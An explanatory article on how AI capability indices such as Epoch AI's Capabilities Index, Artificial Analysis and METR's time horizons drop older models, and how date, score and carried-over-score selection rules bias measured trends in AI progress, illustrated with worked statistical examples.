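# Why AI capability indices leave out older models, and what that does to measured trends

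## What a capability index is and how older models drop out of it

A capability index gives each AI model a single score, calculated from its results on several benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as thousands of exam questions marked right or wrong, or a few dozen programming jobs that a model either completes or fails. Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The research institute Epoch AI and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publish such indices, and the AI developer Anthropic keeps one internally. Analysts plot the scores against release dates to measure how fast AI is improving, but many of these charts include few or no older models.

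A capability index gives each model a single score. This is a crude summary, and it depends on the fact that a model that does well at mathematics tends to do well at most other things. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. For benchmarks from different subject categories, the median was still 0.68.

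### Floor, saturation and replacement

A benchmark can separate models over only part of its scale. Weak models all score near the floor, which is zero or the score expected from random guessing. When strong models all score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated. Lee (2026) recounts in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* how MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to genetics, went from near its floor to saturation in about five years. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-3, the best model when the test appeared in 2020, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much beyond 93% without cheating, and AI companies have stopped reporting the score.

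How many benchmarks count as saturated depends on how saturation is defined. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each of 60 benchmarks with the statistical noise in that gap, and found 29 highly saturated. That count is sensitive to their formula. To stop very large tests from dominating, it treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, which overstates the noise. When they used the true number of questions, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same band of saturation. Saturation was only somewhat more common among older benchmarks: 43% of those under two years old were saturated, against 55% of those over five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant.

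Benchmarks also differ in the span of ability they cover. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two that are equally hard on its index scale. A model needs about 35 more index points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained roughly 15 points a year after early 2024. At that pace, they would cross the useful range of ARC-AGI in under a year and that of WeirdML in a little over two. This fits with *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts the life of most recent benchmarks at one to two years.

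So evaluators keep writing harder tests. In early 2025 the lead author of MMLU helped produce Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model of the day scored 13.4%. The scores on the two tests don't show how much harder the new one is. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that when each replacement test has its own scale, evaluators can't draw a long trend line.

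One remedy is a single test that can measure both weak and strong models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built something close to this for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), because ordinary benchmarks allow no meaningful comparison between models as far apart as GPT-2 and OpenAI's o1. Its tasks take humans anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. This suite has a ceiling too, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Longer tasks are also expensive. Lee calculates that paying one person to work through a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour.

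### The diagonal table

Years of replacement leave a characteristic pattern in the results, which the table below illustrates with invented scores. It lists five models in order of release and four tests in order of difficulty. Scores are in percent, and a dash means nobody ran the test.

| Model | Test 1 (2019, easiest) | Test 2 (2021) | Test 3 (2023) | Test 4 (2025, hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
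| A (2020) | 35 | 3 | – | – |
| B (2022) | 70 | 30 | – | – |
| C (2023) | 93 | 68 | 22 | – |
| D (2024) | – | 92 | 61 | 12 |
| E (2026) | – | – | 94 | 55 |

The scores form a band from the upper left to the lower right. Old models have results on old tests and new models on new tests, so A and E have no test in common. Comparing them requires overlap between tests, meaning models that have taken both tests in a pair. A, B and C all scored 25 to 40 points lower on Test 2 than on Test 1, so we can tell that Test 2 is harder and roughly by how much. C and D link Tests 2 and 3 in the same way, and D and E link Tests 3 and 4. Without C and D, the table would split into two groups of models with no test in common, and there would be no way to place one group relative to the other.

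Real tables are emptier. Ho and colleagues' table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks had scores in 1,324 of its 6,802 cells, just under a fifth. They had already dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

### Three ways to get one scale

Averaging each row of such a table gives one score per model, but those scores are comparable only if every model was given the same tests. C's three results average 61 and D's average 55, although D scored higher than C on both of the tests they share. D's average is lower only because its set of tests was harder.

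Artificial Analysis therefore uses a fixed set of evaluations. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version of the index, 5.0.1, as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. A model missing from the index has no score, and its absence doesn't change the other models' scores. Problems arise when the set changes. Version 4.1.1, in use in August 2026, also had nine evaluations, but five have since been removed and the other four remain only in newer or narrower forms.

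Epoch AI instead fits a statistical model to the incomplete table, using a technique from educational testing for comparing students who took different tests. The fit estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best reproduce the available scores. Leaving out a model removes evidence about how difficult the benchmarks are, so the index scores of the remaining models can change. Epoch AI warns that adding data may also slightly shift the index scores of models whose own results have not changed.

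The remaining method uses people's votes instead of test questions with right answers. Arena, a website formerly called LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their prompt, has them vote for the better one, and converts the votes into ratings with a method similar to the one used in chess. Leaving a model's matches out of the calculation makes its former opponents' ratings less certain, because they rest on fewer comparisons.

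### How older models drop out

Each of these projects has an inclusion rule, a condition a model must meet to receive a score in the index or enter the trend dataset. Older models fail these rules for several reasons, and a single model may fail for more than one of them.

Often nobody ran the newer tests on the older models. Many of the scores for older benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection come from developers' own reports on their models, and a report from 2021 cannot include a test from 2024. When developers stop reporting MMLU, an older benchmark, they also remove the link between their new models and the old ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that the leading developers are disclosing less in general.

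Running the new test on an old model may not help, because the model may score at or near zero. Ho and colleagues give the example of the original GPT and GPT-2, which would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much more capable. For this reason, Epoch AI now requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter its index, so a model whose only results are 4% on a dozen hard benchmarks is left out.

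Older models also drop out for practical reasons. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite and new software in January 2026, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models for which it had time horizons. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available. Others, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed significant changes to the scaffold, the program that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR skipped still others because they were far from the frontier at release and unlikely to change the trend.

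That last judgment is about the time and work an evaluation takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation involves six runs of every task, automatic searches and human reviews for cheating, and at least one to two weeks of calendar time. In May 2026 the same page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. An evaluator with a backlog of new flagships has little reason to spend two weeks on a model from 2021. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* lists similar grounds for withdrawing a model from its matches: the public can no longer reach it, its developer has a newer one in the same series, or several developers offer cheaper and strictly better ones. "Retired model" here means either a model that its developer no longer offers or one that an evaluator no longer tests.

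Finally, an evaluator may exclude models by date. When Epoch AI analysed the trend up to December 2025, its regular index excluded all models released before 2023 because Epoch considered scores from those years too sparse. Epoch added the older models back for that analysis.

### Hidden, removed or frozen

A model removed from a leaderboard can still affect the ratings of the models that remain. In August 2025, LMArena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) that its vote counts would now include matches against models no longer on the leaderboard. The ratings did not change, because their calculation had always included those matches.

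Epoch AI's cut-off at 2023 went further. It removed the older models from the fit, so their results could not contribute to the estimated difficulty of the older benchmarks. Neither leaderboard shows old models, so a reader would have to check the documentation to learn which kind of removal had taken place.

A score can also stay listed after measurement has stopped. METR's long trend line still begins with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but their values come from the old task suite. These are carried-over scores, meaning scores measured with an older test version and reused next to scores from a newer one. They keep the early years on the chart, but using them assumes that the old and new versions measure the same thing on the same scale. Artificial Analysis does something similar on a smaller scale in its index, where one of the nine components is a rating from pairwise comparisons that it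 fixes when it adds the model.

### The frontier trend

Developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so models released around the same time can have very different scores. To measure the pace of progress, analysts usually fit a frontier trend, a line through only those models that had the highest score to date when they were released. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) calls this the default in earlier analyses by both Epoch AI and METR. This method discards most of the data. Of the 149 models in Epoch AI's analysis up to December 2025, only 17 were on the frontier.

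This is why METR could reasonably leave out models that had never been near the lead. But leaving out a model that did lead removes a point from the trend line, perhaps at the early end, where there are few points. A weaker model released a little later may then be counted as the record-holder.

Forecasters extend the trend line into the future. Lee reckons that if time horizons keep doubling every six or seven months, models will manage tasks that take a person a 40-hour working week some time in 2027, and tasks that take a working month in 2028. The slope of an abstract index doesn't translate so directly into what models can do. Epoch AI says the absolute values of its index's slope are meaningless and only relative changes in slope indicate faster or slower progress.

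A bend in the trend suggests that developers have changed how they make models. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Forecasters now watch for a bend caused by AI speeding up AI research. In November 2026 METR reported, after reviewing internal data, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that the rate of acceleration matters for safety because it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase.

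Detection methods can also find bends that aren't there. When Ho and colleagues ran theirs on simulated histories of steady progress, it reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. No available measure of AI capability has equal units, the way a degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the scale, so a bend may come from the scale rather than the models. Epoch AI does claim equal steps for its index, but only "in theory".

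The choice of models adds uncertainty, even for recent models, where data are plentiful. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the METR report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding the company's latest unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times, which Mowshowitz believes made that argument untenable.

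## How missing older models change a measured rate of progress

Leaving older models out of a dataset can raise, lower, or have no effect on the measured rate of progress, depending mostly on why the models are missing. A rule against models released before 2023 and a rule against models with very low scores may exclude many of the same models, but they affect a trend line differently. The worked examples below use invented scores.

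### Removing models by date from a straight trend

Suppose the average score of new models on an index rises by exactly 10 points a year. Developers release twelve models a year, and their scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10 points. One analyst fits a line to all four years of models, while another uses only the last two years. If this scenario were repeated many times, both would get an average slope of 10 points a year, because a trend line estimates the average score at each date and the second analyst still has every model from the last two years.

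Mantz (2019), in *Coping with Selection Effects*, a primer for astronomers, states that selection on the horizontal variable does not bias the slope if that variable has no measurement error. Release dates nearly meet this condition because they have almost no measurement error.

The second analyst does lose precision. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out how much for monthly readings of quantities such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation. When the readings are independent of each other, their approximation is

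standard error of the slope ≈ σ / n^(3/2)

where σ is the scatter around the line and n is the number of years. The standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimated slope. Twelve models a year correspond to monthly readings, so the formula gives a standard error of 1.25 points a year for the first analyst and about 3.5 for the second. Halving the span has multiplied it by 2^(3/2), or about 2.8. The first analyst's estimate will usually fall between 7.5 and 12.5, and the second's anywhere between 3 and 17. With a single year of data the standard error would be 10, as large as the slope itself.

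Having half as many models accounts for only part of this loss. Removing half of them at random from all four years would multiply the standard error by 1.4, but removing the middle half, from the start of the second year to the end of the third, would raise it by just 7%. The standard error depends on the sum of the models' squared distances from the average date, and the middle half of the record contributes only an eighth of that sum. A model from the early end therefore adds far more precision to the estimated slope than one from the middle.

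The formula may also understate the standard error for AI. Developers often release several models built on the same base, so neighbouring scores are likely to fall on the same side of the trend line. Weatherhead and colleagues found that a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large for the same overall scatter.

### Removing models by date from a bent trend

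All of this assumes that the true trend is straight. *Allowing for missing outcome data and incomplete uptake of randomised interventions*, a statistical paper about an alcohol trial, explains that gaps in the data are harmless if they depend only on the predictors and the analyst has fitted the right kind of curve. If the fit leaves out a nonlinear term it needed, then in general the result is valid only when the gaps are random.

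*Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (Kunievsky, 2025) explains a theorem from Yitzhaki (1996) that makes the effect easy to calculate. The slope of a straight line fitted to a curve is a weighted average of the curve's slopes at each date. The weight is greatest at the average date and falls to zero at both ends. If the models are evenly spread over time, and time t runs from 0 at the start of the record to 1 at the end, the weight is 6t(1−t). The middle half of the record then gets 69% of the weight, and the first tenth gets 3%.

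Now let the pace change once, at a fraction c of the way through. Adding up the weights after the bend gives

fitted slope = early slope + (1−c)²(1+2c) × (late slope − early slope)

Take an invented index that rises by 8 points a year for two years and then by 15 points a year for two more.

| Data kept | Bend at c | Weight on the later pace | Fitted slope, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four years | 1/2 | 0.50 | 11.5 |
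| Last three years | 1/3 | 0.74 | 13.2 |
| Last two years | 0 | 1.00 | 15.0 |

Every model's score is the same in all three rows. Each slope is calculated correctly, but an analyst who presents 15 as the pace over all four years overstates it by almost a third. If progress had slowed from 15 to 8 instead, removing the early years would lower the slope from 11.5 to 9.8 and then to 8.

Leaving out older models may raise the measured rate of progress in real AI data. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, and METR found that the doubling time for time horizons may have shortened from seven months to four. A dataset that begins in 2024 would show mostly the faster pace.

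The slope also depends on how the models are spread over time. If releases in the invented example had grown steadily from almost none at the start, the later years would carry more weight, and the slope over all four years would be 12.8 instead of 11.5. Growth in releases therefore pulls the trend towards the recent pace even when no models are left out.

For quantities that grow exponentially, the same averaging applies to doublings per year, not to doubling times. Suppose something doubles every 12 months for two years and then every 4 months for two years. The pace rises from one doubling a year to three, so a single line fitted to all four years gives two doublings a year. That is a doubling time of 6 months, not the 8 months found by averaging 12 and 4.

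Cutting the early years also makes the bend harder to detect, and cutting all the data from before the bend makes it impossible to detect. Suppose the index again has twelve models a year and a scatter of 10 points, and the analyst has kept only one year from before the bend. The standard error of that year's slope is 10 points a year, which is larger than the 7-point change in slope the analyst is looking for.

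### Removing models by score

An evaluator may instead leave out models because they are weak. Suppose five models come out in year 0, scoring 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, and five more come out in year 2, scoring 120, 125, 130, 135 and 140. The average rises from 100 to 130, or 15 points a year. Requiring a score of at least 100 removes the two weakest early models and no recent ones. The year-0 average becomes 105, and the slope drops to 12.5 points a year. A stricter rule lowers the slope further.

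| Minimum score | Year-0 models left | Slope of the average | Slope of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 95 | 4 | 13.75 | 15 |
| 100 | 3 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 105 | 2 | 11.25 | 15 |
| 110 | 1 | 10 | 15 |

The best score rises from 110 to 140 in every row, which is a good reason to fit a frontier trend when weak models are missing. However, if the minimum score exceeds 110, year 0 drops out of the data. In a longer record, the frontier trend would lose its early years, as it does under a cut-off by date.

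Selecting models by score can also make a steady trend appear to bend. If five models are added in year 1, with scores from 105 to 125 and an average of 115, the yearly average for the full set of fifteen models rises by 15 points each year. With a minimum score of 100, the yearly averages are 105, 115 and 130, so progress seems to speed up from 10 points a year to 15. This happens because the minimum removes more weak models from the year that had more of them.

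Mantz demonstrates the flattening in a simulation. He generated 10,000 galaxy clusters whose brightness rose with their mass, and kept only the 658 bright enough for a hypothetical survey to detect. The only low-mass clusters left were unusually bright, so an ordinary fit gave too shallow a slope. A fit that also modelled the undetected clusters recovered the true relationship.

A selection rule can bias a trend even if it uses a different score from the one plotted. Mantz also plotted the temperatures of those 658 clusters, although temperature had played no part in selecting them. The ordinary fit was wrong again, though less visibly, because clusters in his simulation that were bright for their mass also tended to be hot for their mass. Scores on different AI benchmarks are correlated too, so an evaluator that skips models because they did poorly on other benchmarks can bias its own trend,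 even if it chose the models without looking at the scores it plots.

The trend flattens because the evaluator holds models of all dates to the same minimum. If the evaluator instead keeps the best three of the five models at each date, the averages are 105 and 135, and the slope is still 15 points a year. This rule does not change the slope as long as the spread among models stays the same. If the rule becomes stricter over time, the trend steepens. For example, an evaluator that tested all five models in year 0 but only the best one in year 2 would measure a rise from 100 to 140, or 20 points a year.

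Losing strong old models steepens the trend too. If the year-0 leader, with 110 points, is no longer available, the average slope rises to 16.25. The frontier slope rises from 15 to 17.5 because a model with 105 points becomes the early record-holder. Saturation among recent models has the opposite effect. If the evaluator discards scores above 130 as unreliable, the average slope falls to 12.5 and the frontier slope to 10. A frontier trend is distorted less than an average by missing weak models but more by missing strong ones.

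The frontier slope is also more exposed to luck, because the top model on a leaderboard was often both good and lucky in its test run. To correct for this, *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) adjusted first-place scores on 14 benchmarks by about 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. Luck would cancel out if it were equal at both ends of a trend, but the best of fifty scores usually contains more luck than the best of five, so a dataset with few old models and many new ones probably slightly exaggerates the frontier slope.

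### When a gap can be ignored

Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual three definitions. Data are "missing completely at random" when missing values do not differ systematically from observed ones. They are "missing at random" when the recorded data explain any systematic differences, and "missing not at random" when the recorded data do not fully explain them. Despite the name, a strict cut-off by release date counts as missing at random. If an evaluator skips a model because it would have scored near zero, its score is missing not at random.

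In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) used data from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on which 181 of 4,576 models had incomplete results. He found no relationship between the gaps and a model's size, publication date or overall performance, so he dropped those models. This was reasonable, and losing 4% of the data could hardly have made much difference. Such a check can rule out that gaps are completely random, but cannot prove it.

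For a trend line, the three categories of missing data are less useful than a narrower test. Hughes and colleagues show that dropping incomplete cases leaves a regression slope unbiased if the chance of being missing does not depend on the outcome after accounting for the predictors. In an AI trend, the outcome is a model's score and the predictor is its release date. The slope can be unbiased even when data are missing not at random, for instance if the gaps depend on unrecorded values of a predictor. If the gaps depend on the score, the slope is biased unless the true slope is zero.

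An analyst can't tell from the surviving data which case applies, because the scores that would settle it are missing. In *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression*, Gorbach, Morris and Carpenter (2026) tested eight ways of handling simulated gaps that depended on both the outcome and a predictor. None gave unbiased results in every scenario. One of the better methods worked in most scenarios, but only when the researchers supplied nearly correct assumptions about how the missing values differed from the observed ones. They recommend repeating an analysis under several such assumptions to see whether its conclusion holds.

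AI evaluators are better placed than most medical researchers to explain why data are missing, because they wrote the inclusion rules and can publish them. They know less about models that developers withdrew. A developer may well retire its weaker models first, in which case whether a model's score is missing depends on the score itself.

Index builders know which older models are missing. Statisticians call data censored when the cases are known but their values are not, and truncated when some cases are absent and nobody knows how many, as with galaxies too faint for a telescope. *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression* (2020) describes censored regression as the easier problem. Most well-known AI models without scores are censored cases. For example, even without a FrontierMath score for GPT-2, we know that it existed, when it came out and that it would score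 at the floor.

That knowledge is enough for some calculations. The OECD runs PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and has to compare years in which the test covered different shares of that age group. Its *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) assumes that all the teenagers outside the sample would have scored below the median for the whole age group. The OECD can then calculate that median without estimating any missing scores, provided that the sample covers at least half of the age group.

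The same method works for the invented index with a minimum score of 100. Dropping the two weak models raises the year-0 median from 100 to 105 and lowers the slope from 15 to 12.5. Counting them as "somewhere below 100" gives the correct median and slope.

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the missing scores, but this takes more than release dates. Hughes and colleagues point out that when only outcomes are missing, the incomplete cases contain no information about the slope. Predicting an old model's score from its release date would therefore only reproduce the existing trend. Useful predictions need other information about the model, such as its results on older benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) gives some reason to think this could work, since it finds that two underlying dimensions account for most of the pattern in a large table of benchmark scores.

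The software can still fail when results are missing in complex patterns. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports simulations in which mirt, a program that fits the kind of educational-testing model described earlier, returned no estimates for some of these patterns.

### Scores carried over from an older test

Carried-over scores fill a gap, but any difference between the old and new versions of the test changes the fitted slope. Suppose the true pace is 10 points a year over four years, and the evaluator switches halfway to a version that scores every model 5 points lower. The newer models score lower than they would have on the old version, so the fitted slope is 8.1 points a year. If the new version scores every model 5 points higher, the slope is 11.9.

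Weatherhead and colleagues derive the size of this error for independent, evenly spaced readings:

error in the slope ≈ 6 × shift × τ(1−τ) / n

Here τ is the fraction of the record before the change and n is again the number of years. The error is greatest when the change comes halfway through the record, and it is larger in shorter records. The same 5-point shift in the middle of a two-year record would alter the slope by 3.75 points a year.

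The effect can be large enough to create a trend where none exists. Weatherhead and colleagues studied ultraviolet radiation measured in Albuquerque from 1978 to 1990, which dropped suddenly by about 9% in 1986. A single line fitted to all the data fell by 0.85% a year. When they allowed for the drop, the trend became a rise of 0.10% a year, well within its standard error of 0.32. The two estimates differ by 0.95 percentage points a year, close to the 0.94 that the formula predicts. Ozone readings from Huancayo in Peru and temperatures from Hao in the Pacific showed the same effect. Nobody knew what had caused the three jumps, so they may have been real changes in the atmosphere.

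A test can change even when its questions stay the same. In 1986, the US National Assessment of Educational Progress recorded an unexpected fall in reading scores among 9- and 17-year-olds, while 13-year-olds improved slightly (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*). Beaton and colleagues suspected changes in the assessment process but could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data.

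New testing in 1988 helped explain an apparent decline in the 1986 reading results. Rothman (1990) reports in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* that the follow-up analysis concluded the decline probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. The analysis ended with the advice: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Officials left the 1986 results out of their trend report.

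AI scores are sensitive to how and when a model was tested. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* notes that the published results in its collection may differ in prompt, reasoning budget, software, benchmark version and date. When several sources report a score for the same model and benchmark, the collection prioritizes the developer's release announcement. A trend built from such a collection could include scores carried over from earlier tests, even if no evaluator decided to reuse them.

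One remedy is to estimate the jump along with the trend. This removes the bias, but it doubles the standard error of the slope if the jump came halfway through the record. Measuring some of the same things with both instruments makes that increase smaller. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that for a ten-year record with moderately correlated readings, good overlap data reduce the standard error from 1.8 times its normal value to 1.2 times.

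An AI evaluator can get scores for the same models on both versions of a test by running some old models on the new version, as METR did in January 2026. The choice of models matters as much as the number. Suppose the new version lowers weak models' scores by 10 points but doesn't change strong models' scores. An evaluator that re-tests only recent, strong models would find no difference between the versions and wrongly leave the oldest scores unadjusted.

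Keeping the old test running alongside the new one gives the most direct comparison. The United States did this with its school assessment, and according to a paper from the National Assessment Governing Board, the two trend lines "do not quite match up" over the years they share.

When PISA's analysts changed their methods in 2015, they kept the earlier scores rather than recalculating them. To reflect the added uncertainty in comparisons between years, they include a "link error", based on how far countries' average scores move when the analysts put them on the newer scale. For reading, the link error between 2015 and 2018 was 3.93 points. Suppose a country's average had a standard error of 2.5 points in each year. The standard error of the change would be 3.5 points without the link error and 5.3 with it, so an 8-point improvement would be statistically significant only without the link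 error.

A link error covers uncertainty about where the old scores belong on the new scale, but not differences in the skills the two tests measure. In its notes on the 2022 round, the OECD cautions that the change in mathematics scores since 2018 partly reflects how well students do on the topics that the newer test emphasises.

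## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its rules for leaving models out

Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2025, and Anthropic has adapted the method for its internal index. The method can combine results from different tests, so it could in principle place GPT-2 and the best model of 2026 on one scale. But for at least its first eleven months, the index included no models released before 2023.

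### From test scores to capability

The index rests on one equation for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the model's index score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale, and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The expected score rises towards 100% as capability increases above D and falls towards zero as it decreases below D. The larger a is, the faster the score changes around that point.

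Epoch AI gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the equally hard pair from earlier, a difficulty of 145.4. In the table below, the three middle rows are Epoch AI's figures, and the first and last are calculated from the equation.

| Model's index score | Expected on WeirdML (a = 0.08) | Expected on ARC-AGI (a = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 16% | 1% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
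| 166 | 84% | 99% |

ARC-AGI separates a model at 140 from one at 150 better than WeirdML does, but a model at 125 is already at its floor.

Solving the equation for C turns an observed score p, written as a fraction, into an estimate of capability:

C = D + (1/a) × ln(p / (1 − p))

The last term, ln(p / (1 − p)), is the log-odds of the score. It is 0 at 50%, about 1.4 at 80% and about −1.4 at 20%.

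This is enough to compare two models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model took only Test P, a new model took only Test Q, and both scored 50%. Both tests have a slope of 0.1. A third model, released between the two, scored 80% on P and 20% on Q. Its capability is therefore 13.9 points above P's difficulty and 13.9 points below Q's, so Q is 27.7 points harder than P. The old model's capability equals P's difficulty and the new model's equals Q's, so the new model is 27.7 points more capable.

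The example takes the slopes as known, but in practice the fit has to estimate them too, which requires more than one linking model. If two models have taken both tests, and the gap between their log-odds is twice as large on P as on Q, then P's slope is twice Q's. Epoch AI's *Overview* calls the whole procedure stitching the benchmarks together.

All these estimates draw on a modest amount of data. Ho and colleagues, whose paper set out the method, estimated 253 unknowns from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per unknown. The average model had between seven and eight scores.

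### The scale, and why an old model's score can move

The equation depends only on the difference between C and D, multiplied by a. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would therefore leave the expected scores unchanged, as would doubling the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. This means the data don't determine where zero is or how large a point is. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale arbitrary and leaves open the possibility of changing these anchors.

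The paper's capability scores can be roughly converted to index points. On the paper's scale, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65, and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet have 1.81 and 1.97. One unit on that scale therefore equals roughly 24 to 29 index points, depending on which Sonnet version is the anchor, and the paper's frontier trend of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 to 16 index points a year.

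In the equation, a given increase in index points multiplies a model's odds on a benchmark, p/(1 − p), by the same factor wherever on the scale the model starts. Ten more points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. The same number of points may not mean an equal gain by other measures. Epoch AI reports that when the index launched, five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. METR's time horizons have since become one of the index's inputs, so the two measures no longer give independent evidence about a trend.

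The example with Tests P and Q shows how new data can change an old model's score even if nobody tests that model again. Suppose a second linking model takes both tests and scores 80% on P and 30% on Q. Its results alone imply a difference in difficulty of 22.3 points. Combining this with the first model's 27.7 lowers the estimate to about 25. If the new model's score stays fixed, the old model's score rises by almost 3 points.

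Fixing the anchors can also change old scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are fixed at 130 and 150, so if new data suggest that the true gap between them is 5% wider than Epoch AI had thought, the rest of the scale shrinks to fit. A model at 100 would move up to 101.4, and a model at 165 would move down to 163.3. Models far from the two anchors move most, and any model from before 2023 would be well below both.

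For the same reason, the anchors have no uncertainty. Epoch AI changed its method in November 2026 and now fits a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each AI model's capability. It publishes the average of that range, with a 90% interval for the AI model's position relative to the anchors.

### Four benchmarks and a cut-off at 2023

At launch, the index included only models that were released in 2023 or later and had results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI says the four-benchmark minimum is meant to keep scores stable and fair.

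In the online discussion of the launch, one reader questioned the second rule. The reader found the cut-off understandable, assuming that older models could not have used benchmarks released after them, but still thought it was a mistake. The reader argued that today's tests will also saturate, and that Epoch AI could show its method would survive that change by extending the scale back through tests that had already saturated. Epoch AI replied that the assumption was wrong and that there was no technical problem with including older models. It had only sparse data on them and feared that noisy estimates could mislead, but it was trying to collect more. It added that the index already included old tests such as MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and WinoGrande.

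The data were sparse. Ho and colleagues, who also began their main analysis in 2023, set aside about 100 older scores from what they call a handful of models. Their second reason was that such early models are less representative for forecasting. They acknowledged that choosing a start date gives the analyst one more setting to adjust, and so one more way to overfit.

By September 2026 the index had grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* still stated both rules. Epoch AI takes the scores for fourteen of these benchmarks from developers' own reports. Thirteen of the fourteen date from 2016 to 2022, and they are the ones that models from those years are likely to have been tested on.

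Old models may have less reliable scores as well as fewer of them. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results, so it runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which report good and bad results alike. That helps little with a model from 2021 whose only scores come from its developer's paper. When a model has several results on one benchmark, for example at different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI keeps the highest. This creates a different bias, in favour of recent models, because few old models have more than one setting.

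Including old benchmarks but leaving out old models also makes the difficulty of those benchmarks harder to estimate. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is flat. The easiest benchmarks probably have the opposite problem. If a 2024 model scores 95% on HellaSwag, we can tell that the benchmark is easy, but not much about how easy. Scores of 40% or 60% would tell us more, but many of the models that got them came out before 2023.

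An outside reconstruction of the index suggests that few test results now link older models to newer ones. In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab fitted a larger set of benchmarks and separated ability into four skills. Only 6% of the cells in its table contained scores, about six per test-taker. This is not directly comparable with the fifth that were filled in Ho and colleagues' table, because the Lab counted each level of thinking effort as a separate test-taker and included groups of humans. One of the four skills was based mostly on older question-answering tests. No model released after mid-2024 had taken any of the eight tests that measured this skill most purely, and most of the models tested by then were already scoring around 90%.

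The Lab's fit also shows that sparse data can make the placement of older models unstable. Four of its ten runs reached a different solution from the other six. In those four, nine models from 2022 and 2023 ranked higher on the skill of working through long tasks, while nine small models from 2023 and 2024 ranked lower. Both solutions fit the scores equally well, and the results for frontier models did not change. The public index is probably more stable because it fits one skill instead of four, which leaves less room for the solution to vary.

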